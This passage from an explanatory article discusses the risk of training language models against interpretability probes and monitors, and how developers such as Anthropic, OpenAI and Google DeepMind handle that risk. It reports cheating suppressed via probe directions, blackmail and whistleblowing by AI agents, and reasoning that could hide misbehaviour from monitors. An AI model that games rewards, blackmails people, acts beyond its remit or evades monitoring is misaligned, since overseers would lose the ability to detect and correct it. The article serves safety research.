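Inspection tools can also fail together because training changes what they measure. A probe at another layer may offer little protection, since Fel and colleagues' attached harm loss degraded the original probes at many layers. Fitting the reserved probe on different examples may not help much either. In Countdown, a direction derived from invented software tasks suppressed the same cheating as one derived from the model's own tool use. This overlap is useful for training, but it suggests that probes fitted on quite different data can measure much the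 same thing.

Inspecting the model with a different kind of method from the one used in training is more promising. After Fel and colleagues used LEACE on the Waterbirds encoder, a nonlinear probe could still read the background, although linear probes could not. However, McGrath warns that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different they can be. He is more hopeful about activation oracles and similar tools because they can express more complicated relationships.

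One could also reserve the policy's own activations for inspection and use a frozen copy to supply the reward. The reward would then never directly measure the policy's activations, and a separate probe could inspect them after training. The two would still share some blind spots, because text that misleads the frozen copy may also mislead a probe on a policy trained from it. But the probe might detect something the policy represents that a reader of the finished text would miss.

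A reserved test also loses value each time a developer uses it to decide what to change, even if its score never enters the reward. Suppose a bad model passes the test 10 per cent of the time. If a developer trains ten bad versions and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing a bad model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, assuming the results are independent.

### What developers say about their own practice

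In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it does not train against monitoring based on activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error gave the reward code access to it in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such accidents make it harder to tell how well aligned the current models are, and that later models could inherit reasoning that hides misbehaviour.

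Anthropic changes its training in response to what its monitors find, but tries not to optimise against the monitors. When monitoring reveals a problem, the company builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it and tests fixes on that evaluation. The training data for the fix come from a third source, and the original monitoring is held out. For subtler problems, the company first looks for the cause. Its fix for blackmail by AI agents took several months and used data very unlike the blackmail test. It has deliberately left some problems unfixed, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't investigated their causes thoroughly enough.

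In the 2025 study that Mowshowitz discusses, OpenAI advised against putting strong optimisation pressure on the written reasoning of frontier models. This advice does not cover probes on activations.

Nanda works at Google DeepMind, but his post gives his own opinion, not the company's policy. He thought it unlikely that frontier developers would soon train on internal features, because adding them to highly optimised training systems would be difficult. A commenter disagreed, estimating the changes would take a few days at most.

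Smaller developers may adopt the method first. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing RLFR.
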